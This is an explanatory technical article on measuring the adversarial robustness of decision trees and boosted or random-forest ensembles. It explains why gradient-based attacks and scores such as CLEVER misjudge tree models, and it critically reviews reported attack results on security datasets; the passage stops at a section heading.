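# Measuring the robustness of decision trees and other non-neural classifiers

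## What does robustness mean for a decision tree?

Robustness is a classifier's ability to keep giving the right answer when its input changes slightly, whether through an attacker's deliberate change or measurement error. Most research on robustness concerns neural networks. In the 2010s researchers found that they could make an image classifier mislabel a picture by altering its pixels too slightly for a person to notice, and a large literature of attacks, defences and metrics followed. Decision trees, and models that combine many of them, got far less attention. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, called the existing work on them "quite limited" and showed that trees have the same weakness. Noise that a person could hardly see made a model of 200 trees misread handwritten digits.

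Decision trees work so differently from neural networks that defining their robustness takes some care. It helps to start with how a tree makes a prediction.

### Trees, forests and boosted ensembles

A decision tree takes as input a row of numbers, one per feature, such as a loan applicant's income, age and existing debt. Each internal node compares one feature's value with a threshold. If the value is at most the threshold, the input moves to the left branch; otherwise it moves to the right. This repeats until the input reaches a leaf, which stores the prediction. This rule for ties follows *Beyond Robustness* (2021) by Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues. Some software sends a value equal to the threshold to the right instead, which matters only for inputs that sit exactly on a threshold.

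A learning algorithm picks the tree's features and thresholds from labelled examples, working greedily from the root down. At each node it tries possible splits, keeps the one that best separates the classes by some score (classically information gain or Gini impurity), and never revisits the choice. Chen and colleagues point out that most such algorithms ignore how far apart the examples lie, so a split can score very well even when its threshold is very close to many of them.

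One tree is seldom accurate enough, so practitioners combine many into an ensemble. A random forest trains each tree on a different random sample of the data and then averages the outputs or takes a majority vote. Gradient boosting trains the trees one after another, each new tree reducing the error that the earlier ones leave. Its leaves store numbers instead of classes, and the ensemble's score is the sum

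T(x) = T₁(x) + T₂(x) + … + Tₙ(x).

When a gradient-boosted ensemble chooses between two classes, a positive sum of the trees' outputs means one class and a negative sum the other. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost are the common implementations of gradient boosting. For most questions about robustness, it hardly matters whether an ensemble adds or averages its trees' outputs. Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026) develop their analysis for sums in *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* and note that it works unchanged for the averages of a random forest.

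### Cells

An input affects the output only through the results of the comparisons, no matter how large the ensemble is. Two inputs that fall on the same side of every threshold in every tree therefore get exactly the same score. The thresholds on each feature divide its axis into intervals. Together, the intervals for all features divide the input space into boxes, or cells, and the output is constant within each cell. Naik and colleagues rewrite each input as a list of yes-or-no answers, one for every threshold in the ensemble, so all inputs in a cell have the same list.

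If feature f has m_f different thresholds, the grid has (m₁ + 1)(m₂ + 1)…(m_k + 1) cells. Neighbouring cells can hold the same value, because a threshold deep in one branch doesn't affect inputs that never reach it. The number of cells still grows very quickly. The largest models Naik and colleagues tested their method on had 100 trees and a depth of 6. A model of that size can contain 6,300 splits. If those splits were all different and spread evenly over ten features, the grid would have about 10²⁸ cells, which is too many to list one by one.

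A simple example is a toy ensemble of three trees, each with a single split, over two features, x1 and x2. The ensemble adds the trees' outputs and predicts class + when the sum is positive.

| Tree | Split | Output if true | Output otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x1 at most 4 | −1 | +2 |
| 2 | x1 at most 6 | +2 | −1 |
| 3 | x2 at most 3 | −2 | +0.5 |

Feature x1 has two thresholds and x2 has one, so there are 3 × 2 = 6 cells, with these scores:

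| | x1 at most 4 | x1 above 4, at most 6 | x1 above 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **x2 above 3** | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| **x2 at most 3** | −1 | 2 | −1 |

The test input (5, 5) has true class +. Tree 1 gives +2 because 5 is above 4, tree 2 gives +2 because 5 is at most 6, and tree 3 gives +0.5 because 5 is above 3. The score is 4.5, so the ensemble classifies the input correctly. The inputs (4.1, 3.1) and (6, 900) also score 4.5 because they lie in the same cell. The score does not depend on where in the cell an input lies. At an edge it jumps, for example from 4.5 at (6, 5) to 1.5 as soon as x1 exceeds 6. The standard attacks on neural networks rely on the gradient, which is zero inside a cell.

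### Where these models are at work

Tree ensembles are a standard tool for tabular data, which is data arranged in rows and columns. In *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025) write that trees remain a prominent choice in sensitive fields such as health care and finance, partly because of low computing requirements and small datasets. Chen and colleagues mention fraud and malware detection. Credit scoring and network intrusion detection also use tabular data, with one row per applicant or connection.

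For years boosted trees were also the most accurate choice for such data, or close to it, but they no longer have a general lead. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 models on 51 datasets and found that the best neural networks equalled or beat boosted trees once each model was tuned and ensembled. Tabular foundation models did best on small datasets. These are neural networks that learn from a large collection of tables in advance and then classify rows of a new table from labelled examples, without further training. The gap has since widened on that benchmark. A tuned ensemble of LightGBM models ranked 25th of 99 entries in a leaderboard snapshot of October 2026. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026) reproduce the snapshot in *TabAbax*, the report on their own foundation model.

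Trees remain competitive with neural networks. *OmniTabBench* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) ran models at their default settings on 1,815 datasets and took the best result from each family. Boosted trees came first on 31.6% of the datasets, conventional neural networks on 33.9% and the foundation model TabPFN on 34.5%. That sample includes only datasets small enough for TabPFN. *Beyond IID* (Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues, 2026) found that trees and conventional networks still outperformed the open foundation models on tables with more than 100,000 training rows and on grouped data, where the test rows come from people, hospitals or countries absent from the training set. This result is more credible because several of the researchers behind it develop foundation models themselves. All these rankings measure error on test rows that nobody has tampered with.

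### Which changes the attacker may make

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed, within allowed limits, so that the classifier gets it wrong. A person who wants a loan, or wants a stolen card to work, has a reason to make such changes. The usual illustration for tree models is a malicious program modified just enough for the classifier to label it harmless.

A threat model specifies what the attacker knows and which changes to the input are "within allowed limits". Without such limits, anyone could make a classifier wrong about an applicant by swapping in a different applicant's data. A white-box attacker knows the whole model, including all its thresholds and leaf values, while a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs. Calzavara and colleagues write A(x) for the set of all versions of x that the attacker can produce, and this set can have any shape.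 The threat model also assumes that every input in A(x) still belongs to the true class of x. If the limits are so loose that a bad loan could really become a good one, a classifier that gives the changed loan the same prediction is making a mistake.

Most papers define A(x) by a number ε, called the perturbation budget, and a norm that measures the size of a change. The altered input is x + δ, where δ is the list of changes to the features. Four norms are common.

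| Norm | Size of the change δ | For δ = (3, −4) |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | number of features that change | 2 |
| L1 | sum of the absolute changes | 7 |
| L2 | square root of the sum of the squared changes | 5 |
| L∞ | largest absolute change to any one feature | 4 |

An L0 budget of 2 lets the attacker change any two features by any amount, while an L∞ budget of 2 lets the attacker change every feature by up to 2 each. (L0 is not strictly a norm, but it is usually grouped with the others.) A change is never larger in L∞ than in L2, or in L2 than in L1. The same ε therefore gives the attacker the most freedom under L∞ and the least under L1, so a robustness figure means little unless the norm is reported with it.

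The units matter as well. If one feature is age in years and another is income in dollars, a budget of 5 allows a sizeable change to the first and almost none to the second. Chen and colleagues reduce this problem by rescaling every feature to run from 0 to 1, so that ε = 0.1 means a tenth of each feature's range.

According to Gerlach and colleagues, L∞ is the most studied norm. It suits trees because the set of inputs within L∞ distance ε of x is a box with sides parallel to the axes, and so is every cell. Each split also tests only one feature, so an example can cross it only if that feature lies within ε of the threshold.

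Choosing the size of ε is less straightforward. Gerlach and colleagues write that, to the best of their knowledge, earlier work had set it arbitrarily for each dataset. Their procedure trains an ordinary random forest, then searches for the ε at which worst-case changes reduce its accuracy by a tenth. This gives values of ε that have a comparable effect on different datasets. However, the values depend on the weaknesses of one particular forest (on the more complex datasets, deeper trees tended to produce a smaller ε), and the procedure doesn't show whether a real attacker could make changes of that size.

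### Stability, robust accuracy and distance

Calzavara and colleagues distinguish two properties that people often confuse, stability and robustness. A classifier is stable at an input x if it gives every input in A(x) the same prediction as x. It is robust at x if it is stable there and its prediction is correct. Stability alone is trivial to achieve, since a classifier that predicts "no fraud" for every input is stable everywhere even though it never detects fraud.

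Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs at which the classifier is robust. It cannot exceed ordinary accuracy, and the two are equal at a budget of zero. Chen and colleagues illustrate how much they can differ with ten points in a plane. A horizontal split, which an ordinary learning algorithm would choose, classifies eight of the points correctly. But all ten lie so close to the split that an attacker with a small L∞ budget can move any of them across it, so the robust accuracy is 0. A vertical split classifies only seven correctly, but all seven stay correct under the same attack.

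Papers use different definitions of the same terms. Gerlach and colleagues define adversarial accuracy as the fraction of inputs at which the prediction does not change, whether or not it is correct. Taken literally, this gives a constant classifier a perfect score. Their attack success rate is 1 minus the ratio of adversarial accuracy to ordinary accuracy, so a constant classifier with 60% accuracy would get a success rate of about −67%. Presumably they count only correct predictions in practice. Comparing numbers from two papers requires first checking whether each counts only correct predictions.

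The minimum adversarial distance is the size, in the chosen norm, of the smallest change that makes the classifier wrong on a given input. It is zero if the classifier is already wrong. Unlike robust accuracy, it doesn't require choosing a budget in advance. Once these distances are known for a whole test set, the robust accuracy at any budget ε is the share of inputs whose distance is greater than ε.

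Because a tree's prediction can jump at a threshold, there is not always a smallest change that makes it wrong. Suppose an input lies 1 unit to the right of a threshold and its prediction would become wrong on the left. A change of exactly 1 puts it on the threshold, which counts as left, so the smallest change is 1. If an input instead lies 1 unit to the left and its prediction would become wrong on the right, a change of exactly 1 is not enough, but any larger change that stays close to 1 is. The attacker can therefore only approach 1, as closely as the computer's number format permits. Both inputs have a minimum adversarial distance of 1, yet at a budget of exactly 1 only the second is robust. This seldom matters much in real data unless the features are whole numbers.

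### Attacks give one bound, verifiers the other

Whether a classifier is robust at an input x depends on how it classifies every input in A(x), and there are usually infinitely many. Two kinds of algorithm address this problem in opposite ways.

An attack searches for an adversarial example. Chen and colleagues use one on trees that needs only the model's outputs. It picks a direction, uses binary search to find how far the input must move in that direction before the prediction changes, and then adjusts the direction to shorten the distance. If it finds an adversarial example at distance 0.2, the minimum adversarial distance is at most 0.2, but a nearer example may exist in a direction the search never tried. If it finds none within the budget, one may still exist that the search missed. Robust accuracy measured with an attack is therefore an upper bound on the true figure, and a poor attack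 makes a classifier look more robust than it is.

A verifier tries to prove that no adversarial example exists within the budget. Urban and Miné (2021) explain in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* that any such tool must be sound, meaning that whatever it proves is true. A sound verifier may still be incomplete, meaning that it can fail to prove a true statement and instead raise a false alarm or give no answer.

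Trees allow a simple verifier that is sound but incomplete, and Calzavara and colleagues use its central step. The verifier passes the whole L∞ box around an input down each tree, following both branches wherever the box extends across a threshold, to find which classes that tree can output in the box. If more than half of the trees can output only +, the majority vote is + throughout the box and the classifier is stable there. However, the vote can also be stable when the verifier cannot confirm it. For example, in a box where a single feature x runs from 0 to 3, one tree might output − only when x ≤ 1, a second only when 1 < x ≤ 2, and a third only when x > 2. Two of the three trees output + at every point, so the vote never changes. But the verifier treats each tree separately, and each can output either class somewhere in the box, so the result is inconclusive.

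An incomplete verifier gives a lower bound on robust accuracy, because it may fail to prove that a robust input is robust. An attack gives an upper bound. Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 test inputs correctly, an attack succeeds on 300 of those, and a verifier proves stability for 450 others. The robust accuracy then lies between 45% and 60%, and the gap comes from the 150 undecided inputs. The attack alone would give the 60% upper bound but wouldn't show how far below it the robust accuracy could be.

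A verifier that is both sound and complete gives the exact value. Such algorithms exist for tree ensembles. Gerlach and colleagues consider exact verification generally possible for these models, although it requires a lot of computation, but not for state-of-the-art neural networks. They also say that checking whether any adversarial example exists within a fixed budget is potentially much easier than finding the nearest one, because the check can stop as soon as it finds an example.

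An exact method may still not give an exact answer, though. In the experiments of Gerlach and colleagues, verification time rose steeply with the depth and number of trees. An algorithm that hits its time limit leaves inputs undecided, so its result is again a pair of bounds. Urban and Miné add that some tools are sound only for an idealised program, such as one that calculates with real numbers where the actual software rounds. Boosted ensembles add up many leaf values, so such a proof could fail where the sum is very close to zero.

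## Why do tests made for neural networks misjudge trees?

A neural network's output changes without jumps as its input changes, so it has a gradient almost everywhere. The gradient is a list of slopes, one per feature, showing how fast the output rises or falls as that feature grows. Most robustness tests for networks rely on these slopes. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026) calls attacks that use them the "de facto benchmark" and describes them as a theoretical worst case. Calling them a worst case is too strong even for networks, because a slope gives the best direction only for very small changes. In a tree ensemble, every slope is zero inside a cell and undefined at a jump, so the same tests either fail to run or return a number unrelated to robustness.

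### Attacks that follow the gradient

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) uses the loss L(x, y), a number that grows as the output fits the true class y less well. It changes every feature by ε at once, in whichever direction raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and sign replaces each slope with +1, −1 or 0. At the toy ensemble's test input (5, 5), both slopes are zero, so x′ = x for any budget. The measured accuracy under attack would therefore equal ordinary accuracy, which looks like perfect robustness. If the input lay exactly on a threshold where the score jumps, the formula would be undefined.

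Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many such steps, each of a smaller size α. If a step carries the point outside the budget, PGD moves it back to the nearest point inside. As elShehaby and Matrawy describe it, PGD also starts at a random point within the budget instead of at x. When the slopes are zero, the point stays where it started, so running PGD on a tree ensemble amounts to making one random guess.

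Some software prevents this mistake. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018) describes an open-source library whose gradient-based attacks accept only classifiers that can supply gradients. Someone who tries to run FGSM on an XGBoost model with this library should get an error message instead of a wrong figure.

### Scores computed from the gradient

The same library offers metrics that need no attack. One is loss sensitivity, the average size of the loss gradient over n test inputs:

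LS = (1/n) · Σ ‖∇L(xᵢ, yᵢ)‖₂

A lower value indicates a smoother model. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) used a similar quantity, with the L1 norm, to study how networks memorise their training data. A tree ensemble scores 0, the best possible value, unless a test input lies on a jump in the model's output. A forest that a tiny change can fool therefore gets the same score as one whose output never changes.

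Another metric, empirical robustness, is the average relative size of the changes made by a chosen attack, counting only the inputs where the attack succeeded. It therefore doesn't measure how often the attack succeeds. If an attack fools a model on 2 inputs out of 100, each with a change of 1%, the metric is 0.01, the same as for a model fooled on all 100 by changes of that size. If the attack never succeeds, as with FGSM on trees, the metric is undefined because there are no changes to average.

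CLEVER, short for Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness, is more ambitious. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, wanted an estimate of the distance within which no adversarial example exists, without running any attack. They begin with the margin g(x) = f_c(x) − f_j(x), the score of the predicted class c minus the score of another class j. The prediction can switch to j only once g has fallen to 0. If g cannot change by more than L per unit of distance, an attacker at x₀ has to travel at least g(x₀)/L to get there. Such an L is called a Lipschitz constant, and it satisfies

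|g(x) − g(y)| ≤ L · ‖x − y‖ₚ

for every pair of points x and y in the region. When g is smooth, the smallest valid L is the largest size that its gradient reaches anywhere in the region. The norm for the gradient is the q with 1/p + 1/q = 1, so for L∞ changes one adds up the absolute slopes. Weng and colleagues consider only a ball of radius R around x₀, which gives a local Lipschitz constant and the guarantee

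minimum adversarial distance ≥ min(g(x₀)/L, R).

The R is there because a local constant says nothing about points outside the ball.

Finding the largest gradient in the ball exactly isn't feasible for an image classifier, so CLEVER estimates it. In the experiments, it drew 500 batches of 1,024 random points, kept the largest gradient size from each batch, and fitted a reverse Weibull distribution to these maxima. This distribution, used in extreme value statistics, has a finite upper end, which serves as the estimate of L. If the resulting score exceeds the distance found by an attack, it is certainly wrong as a lower bound. For two image networks, MobileNet and ResNet-50, the score stayed below the distance found by two strong attacks on at least 96% of the images. For a third, Inception-v3, the share was lower but at least 75%.

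On the toy ensemble, the margin at (5, 5) is 4.5, and all 512,000 sampled gradients are zero because a random point has no chance of landing exactly on an edge. The estimate of L is therefore 0, the quotient 4.5/0 is infinite, and the score becomes R. Fitting a distribution to 500 identical zeros may also fail, and the result then depends on how the software handles the failure. With R = 5, the value in the experiments, a score of R would mean that no adversarial example lies within distance 5, but the ensemble misclassifies (7, 3), which is 2 away in L∞.

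The error comes from applying the theory where its assumption of a finite L fails. The toy score jumps by 3 at x1 = 6 however close together the two points are, so no finite L satisfies the inequality across that edge. Treating L as infinite gives a guaranteed distance of 0, which is true but useless. Sampling gives a false guarantee of R. Weng and colleagues extend their proof to networks whose slope changes abruptly, but the output of those networks still has no jumps.

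Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, raised this objection with a network rather than a tree. He rounds each input up to the next multiple of 1/c, h(x) = ceil(cx)/c, and passes the result to an ordinary, vulnerable network. With c = 255 this reduces the input to 8 bits of precision, so the network is about as easy to fool as before. But its gradient is now zero almost everywhere, so CLEVER treats the network as constant. To address the reply that CLEVER was never meant for functions with jumps, he replaces each jump with a very steep ramp, which makes the function Lipschitz continuous. Samples are less likely to land on a ramp the narrower the ramps are, and CLEVER gives no warning when this happens.

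*On Extensions of CLEVER (2018)*, a follow-up to the original paper, responds that sampling many points makes CLEVER likely to escape a small region of useless gradients. For a rounding layer, it substitutes a smooth function when computing the gradient. This is reasonable for a network, because rounding changes its input only slightly and the rest of the model is differentiable. A tree ensemble has no underlying differentiable model, so someone has to construct one. CLEVER is still used for networks, and *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning (2026)*, a review, lists it among the ways to estimate a Lipschitz constant.

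### Attacks that need only outputs

A black-box attack can run on any classifier, and that makes it the more likely source of a misleading figure for trees. ZOO, short for zeroth-order optimisation, estimates each slope by raising one feature by a small δ and dividing the change in the loss by δ:

slope of feature j ≈ (L(x + δeⱼ, y) − L(x, y)) / δ

where eⱼ has a 1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. At (5, 5) these differences are zero for any δ below 1, because the point never leaves its cell. A δ of 1.5 brings x1 to 6.5 and lowers the score from 4.5 to 1.5, so the attack would learn that x1 matters. But it would still learn nothing about x2. Raising x2 from 5 never changes the score, while lowering it to 3 or less is exactly what an attacker needs to do.

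Random guessing does much better here. In the L∞ box of radius 2.5 around (5, 5), both features run from 2.5 to 7.5. The ensemble is wrong where x2 is at most 3 and x1 lies outside the middle cell. The first condition holds over a tenth of x2's range, and the second over three fifths of x1's. A random point therefore has a 6% chance of being an adversarial example, and the chance that 150 random points all miss is about 1 in 11,000.

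Guessing works only because there are two features. If ten features each had to land in the right tenth of their range, the chance would be one in ten billion. Square Attack avoids most of this difficulty by keeping any random change that raises the loss and building on it. In the toy example, a change that takes x1 past 6 lowers the score from 4.5 to 1.5, so the attack keeps it. A later change to x2 can then complete the attack, so the two features don't have to be right at the same time. The method uses the model's score rather than a slope, and it works only if the score falls at some intermediate stage.

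HopSkipJump uses only the predicted class. It takes a point that the model already misclassifies and runs a binary search between that point and the original input to find where the class changes. Then it samples random points nearby to estimate which way the boundary faces, moves in that direction and searches again. From the misclassified point (7.5, 2.5), the first binary search on the toy ensemble ends close to (7, 3), which happens to be a nearest adversarial example. The flat regions of the score that make ZOO fail don't affect this search because the labels still differ on the two sides of the boundary.

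### Five attacks on four security datasets

In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarey (2026) measured how much the choice of attack matters. They trained random forests and XGBoost models on phishing web addresses (48 features) and on three sets of network traffic: UNSW-NB15 (43 features), NF-ToN-IoT (10) and HIKARI-2021 (83). They attacked these models with ZOO, HopSkipJump and Square Attack. They used FGSM and PGD only on a small neural network, which they trained on just the first two datasets.

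Their measure, the Robustness Index (RI), is the average accuracy under attack over all budgets up to a maximum:

RI = (1/ε_max) · ∫ Acc(ε) dε, from ε = 0 to ε_max

They rescaled every feature to a standard deviation of 1 and set ε_max to 0.3, so no feature can change by more than 0.3 standard deviations. They approximated the integral with ten evenly spaced budgets, starting at zero. Averaging over budgets avoids an arbitrary choice of one ε. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, found that changing ε reordered nearly every defence in a benchmark of image classifiers. The RI still depends on ε_max, so two values are comparable only if they use the same ε_max.

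| Dataset | Model | No attack | ZOO | HopSkipJump | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Random forest | 0.977 | 0.915 | 0.805 | 0.793 |
| Phishing | XGBoost | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.653 | 0.362 |
| UNSW-NB15 | Random forest | 0.964 | 0.806 | 0.844 | 0.184 |
| UNSW-NB15 | XGBoost | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.806 | 0.299 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.679 | 0.517 | 0.482 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | XGBoost | 0.998 | 0.973 | 0.516 | 0.460 |
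| HIKARI-2021 | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.654 | 0.619 | 0.492 |
| HIKARI-2021 | XGBoost | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.894 | 0.438 |

The "no attack" column is ordinary accuracy, and the other columns are RI values. On the phishing data, ZOO has almost no effect on XGBoost, which has an RI of 0.980, but Square Attack lowers it to 0.362. A wrong choice of attack can also reverse a comparison between models. XGBoost looks more robust than the random forest on every dataset under ZOO, but does worse on three of the four under Square Attack, although by less than 0.06 on two of those three.

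A lack of queries does not seem to explain ZOO's failure. On the phishing data, it used 980 queries per input at each budget, while Square Attack used 150. Rajhans and Khawarey also varied the share of features that ZOO probes from 12% to 100%, and the number of attack steps from 20 to 200. Neither change affected the RI of XGBoost on phishing. On UNSW-NB15, probing more features lowered it from 0.964 to 0.852, which is still far above 0.299. They conclude that the failure is intrinsic to a stepwise output. But neither test varied δ, and the size of δ determines whether ZOO can detect a change in a stepwise output.

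ZOO works somewhat better on the random forests. Rajhans and Khawarey attribute this to averaging, which they say smooths a forest's boundaries. But a forest's output is also constant inside each cell. On the first two datasets, the forest's trees went to depth 12, which allows up to 4,095 splits per tree, while XGBoost's went to depth 6, which allows up to 63. A small step is more likely to cross a threshold when there are more of them, so depth could explain the difference just as well.

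They also suggest that ZOO does better when there are fewer features, but the forest's lowest RI under ZOO, 0.654, is on HIKARI-2021, which has the most features. They base the suggestion on the forest's RI falling from 0.949 on UNSW-NB15, with 43 features, to 0.679 on NF-ToN-IoT, with 10. The 0.949 conflicts with their own results table, which has 0.806, and with a rerun elsewhere in the paper, which gives 0.809. The paper's discussion also puts XGBoost's RI under ZOO at 0.97 to 0.99 on all four datasets, but the table has 0.886 for UNSW-NB15.

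The samples are small, with 300 inputs for ZOO and Square Attack and 120 for HopSkipJump. The standard error of an accuracy is up to 3 percentage points with 300 inputs and up to about 4.5 with 120, so the forest's 0.805 and 0.793 on phishing are indistinguishable. HopSkipJump also had too few queries, with 8 iterations of 20 samples each, so its high values on HIKARI-2021 may show only that it stopped too early. Most figures come from a single run, but the main one, the gap between ZOO and Square Attack on XGBoost, was measured over five random seeds. It averaged between 0.534 and 0.575 on the four datasets, with a standard deviation of at most 0.035. This is good evidence that ZOO, as run in these tests, badly overstates the robustness of XGBoost.

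Rajhans and Khawarey ran no exact verifier, so XGBoost's true RI on the tested inputs could be anywhere at or below 0.362, although they write that Square Attack reveals the model's "true vulnerability". The figures also don't establish that the phishing forest is more robust than XGBoost, because 0.793 and 0.362 are both upper bounds and Square Attack may be worse at fooling forests. For networks, Scionis and colleagues recommend running many attacks and keeping the smallest successful change for each input, which tightens the bound without making it exact. A verifier for tree ensembles was readily available, since the library of Nicolae and colleagues has one in the same module as CLEVER and loss sensitivity. The attacks also don't check whether the altered row of data could exist.

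Testing with the wrong attack could mislead a team about whether retraining helps. Rajhans and Khawarey used Square Attack to alter copies of training examples, added them to the training set, enlarging it by a quarter, and trained the models again. On phishing, the RI of XGBoost under Square Attack rose from 0.372 to 0.755 with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy. Under ZOO it fell from 0.977 to 0.928, so a team that tested only with ZOO would have concluded that the retraining did harm. The gain under Square Attack may be overstated, because the same attack produced the added training examples. The forest's RI on phishing fell under Square Attack, from 0.769 to 0.720.

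A badly tuned test can overstate the robustness of even a classifier with a proper gradient. On the phishing data, PGD was a weaker attack on the neural network than single-step FGSM, with an RI of 0.725 against 0.610. PGD took ten steps of 0.01. Rajhans and Khawarey say that ten such steps cover the full budget of 0.30, but they add up to only 0.10, so PGD stayed well short of the limit at the larger budgets. On UNSW-NB15, steps of 0.05 or more made PGD stronger than FGSM.

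### Explanations under attack

Security analysts often look at why a model raised an alarm as well as at the alarm itself. SHAP is a common method for this, and it splits a prediction into one contribution per feature. Rajhans and Khawarey ask how much these contributions shift under attack. They write D(ε) for the average absolute shift, over features and test inputs, at budget ε, and define the Explainability Stability Index (ESI) as

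ESI = 1 − (1/ε_max) · ∫ D(ε)/D(ε_max) dε, from ε = 0 to ε_max.

Dividing by D(ε_max) keeps the index between 0 and 1 as long as the shift never shrinks when the budget grows. It also removes all information about the size of the shift, so the ESI would be the same if every contribution shifted a thousand times less. A shift that grows linearly with the budget gives 0.5, and one that is at full size from the smallest budget onwards gives a value near 0. If the attack changes no contribution, the index is undefined (0/0).

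Under ZOO, XGBoost scored between 0.056 and 0.159 on the four datasets, and the forests scored between 0.140 and 0.287. XGBoost's low scores cannot show that its explanations shifted substantially under changes too weak to alter its predictions, as Rajhans and Khawarey conclude. The RI uses the trapezoidal rule, so with ten evenly spaced budgets its lowest possible value is 1/18, or 0.056, if the shift never shrinks as the budget grows. XGBoost has exactly this score on HIKARI-2021, which means its explanations had already shifted as far as they ever would at the smallest budget, but that shift could have been large or small.

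For trees, the version of SHAP in these experiments depends on the input only through the comparisons at the nodes, so the contributions, like the predictions, are constant inside a cell. Because the contributions shifted, ZOO must have moved some inputs across thresholds, but it seldom moved them into a cell with the wrong class.

The comparison between the forest and XGBoost is shaky. Under Square Attack, the forest kept its higher ESI on phishing and UNSW-NB15, tied on NF-ToN-IoT, and scored lower on HIKARI-2021 (0.093 against XGBoost's 0.176). Rajhans and Khawarey call that reversal an artefact of the normalisation, because XGBoost's contributions on HIKARI-2021 shifted about ten times as much as the forest's in absolute terms. But if the normalisation can reverse the order on one dataset, it may also have produced the order on the others. The absolute shifts don't settle the question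 either, because SHAP measures XGBoost's contributions in log-odds and the forest's in probabilities.

### Replacing hard splits with soft ones

A different remedy is to give the trees a gradient. Castiglione, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Scalable Whitebox Attacks on Tree-based Models*, take a finished ensemble and replace each hard comparison with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. For a node that compares feature j with the threshold v, the share of the input that goes to the "above" branch is

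s = 1 / (1 + exp(−(xⱼ − v)/(τσⱼ)))

and the rest, 1 − s, goes to the other branch. Here σⱼ is the standard deviation of the feature and τ is a setting called the temperature. An input now reaches every leaf to some degree. The weight of a leaf is the product of the shares along its path, and the tree's output is the weighted sum of its leaf values. In the toy ensemble, tree 1 becomes −1 + 3s, which climbs gradually from −1 to 2 around x1 = 4.

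The temperature controls a compromise. In the toy example let the width τσ be the same for both features, and compare three values.

| Width τσ | Slope of the smoothed score in x2 at (5, 5) | Smoothed score at (7.5, 2.5), where the real score is −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | −1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.09 | −0.19 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.47 |

At a width of 0.05, the smoothed model copies the trees almost perfectly, but like theirs, its slope is too small to follow. At a width of 5, the slope is usable but the copy is poor. Its score is positive everywhere in the box of radius 2.5, although the real ensemble misclassifies 6% of that box. Castiglione and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.026 on a breast cancer dataset, 0.052 on German credit data and 0.105 on a salary dataset, so the temperature needs tuning for each dataset. Any adversarial example found this way also has to be tested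 on the original trees, since the copy may be the only model that misclassifies it.

In the toy example, the smoothed slope in x1 at (5, 5) is exactly zero at every temperature, because the input lies halfway between the thresholds at 4 and 6 and moving x1 in either direction seems equally good. An attack that follows the slopes lowers x2, leaves x1 unchanged and ends at (5, 2.5), where the real score is 2 and the prediction is still correct. A small random change to x1 breaks the tie. Castiglione and colleagues add such noise to one feature at a time. On German credit data, this reduced the accuracy of XGBoost under attack from 42.5% to 36.3%, though with standard deviations above 8 points over three folds.

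Computing the full gradient means visiting every node of every tree. A faster method, which follows a single random path through each tree using the sigmoid shares as probabilities, gave almost the same results.

They compared the attack with three others on random forests and XGBoost models, using a budget defined by rank. A budget of 0.2 lets a feature move by 20 percentile points of its training distribution. These are XGBoost's accuracies at a budget of 0.2.

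| Dataset | No attack | Random changes | NES | GenAttack | Smoothed trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 75.3% | 72.9% | 41.5% | 25.4% | 42.3% |
| Adult salary | 85.3% | 44.7% | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Breast cancer | 96.0% | 84.5% | 9.1% | 7.4% | 7.6% |

Random changes without feedback are weak, as expected with more than two features. More surprisingly, NES nearly matches the smoothed trees. Like ZOO, it estimates gradients from the model's outputs, but it draws random samples instead of moving one feature at a time. Rajhans and Khawarey conclude from ZOO's failure that black-box attacks based on gradients are insufficient for tree ensembles. The NES figures suggest a narrower conclusion, that the probes have to reach beyond the cell, but the datasets and budgets differ too much between the two papers to be sure.

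GenAttack, which evolves a population of candidate changes and uses no gradient, found far more adversarial examples on the German credit data than the attack that uses smoothed trees, but it took about 90 seconds, compared with 0.33 seconds for the other attack. The smoothed-tree attack had a smaller speed advantage over NES. Castiglione and colleagues claim that the version that computes the full gradient is more than ten times faster than NES, but the running times they plot put it at most about five times faster. The version that follows one random path per tree reaches about eleven times faster, on the salary data.

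CLEVER is still unsuitable for trees after smoothing, partly because its score describes the smoothed copy rather than the original ensemble. The copy has a finite Lipschitz constant, but a jump of size J becomes a ramp with a maximum slope of J/(4τσ), so the guaranteed distance shrinks towards zero as the temperature τ falls and the copy becomes more faithful. At low temperatures, the ramps are also so narrow that random samples miss them, which is the situation Goodfellow constructed.

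Smoothing helps attacks, but they still give only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Castiglione and colleagues did not run an exact verifier, and they say they cannot guarantee that the test finds every weakness. Their results on the German credit data confirm that it can miss some. XGBoost kept 42.3% accuracy under the attack without noise, but GenAttack showed that its robust accuracy was at most 25.4%.

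## How is the distance to the nearest misclassified input computed?

Calculating the minimum adversarial distance exactly requires accounting for every nearby input. This is possible for tree models because they divide the input space into boxes and give the same output everywhere inside a box, so only the point in each box nearest to the original input needs to be considered.

### A single tree

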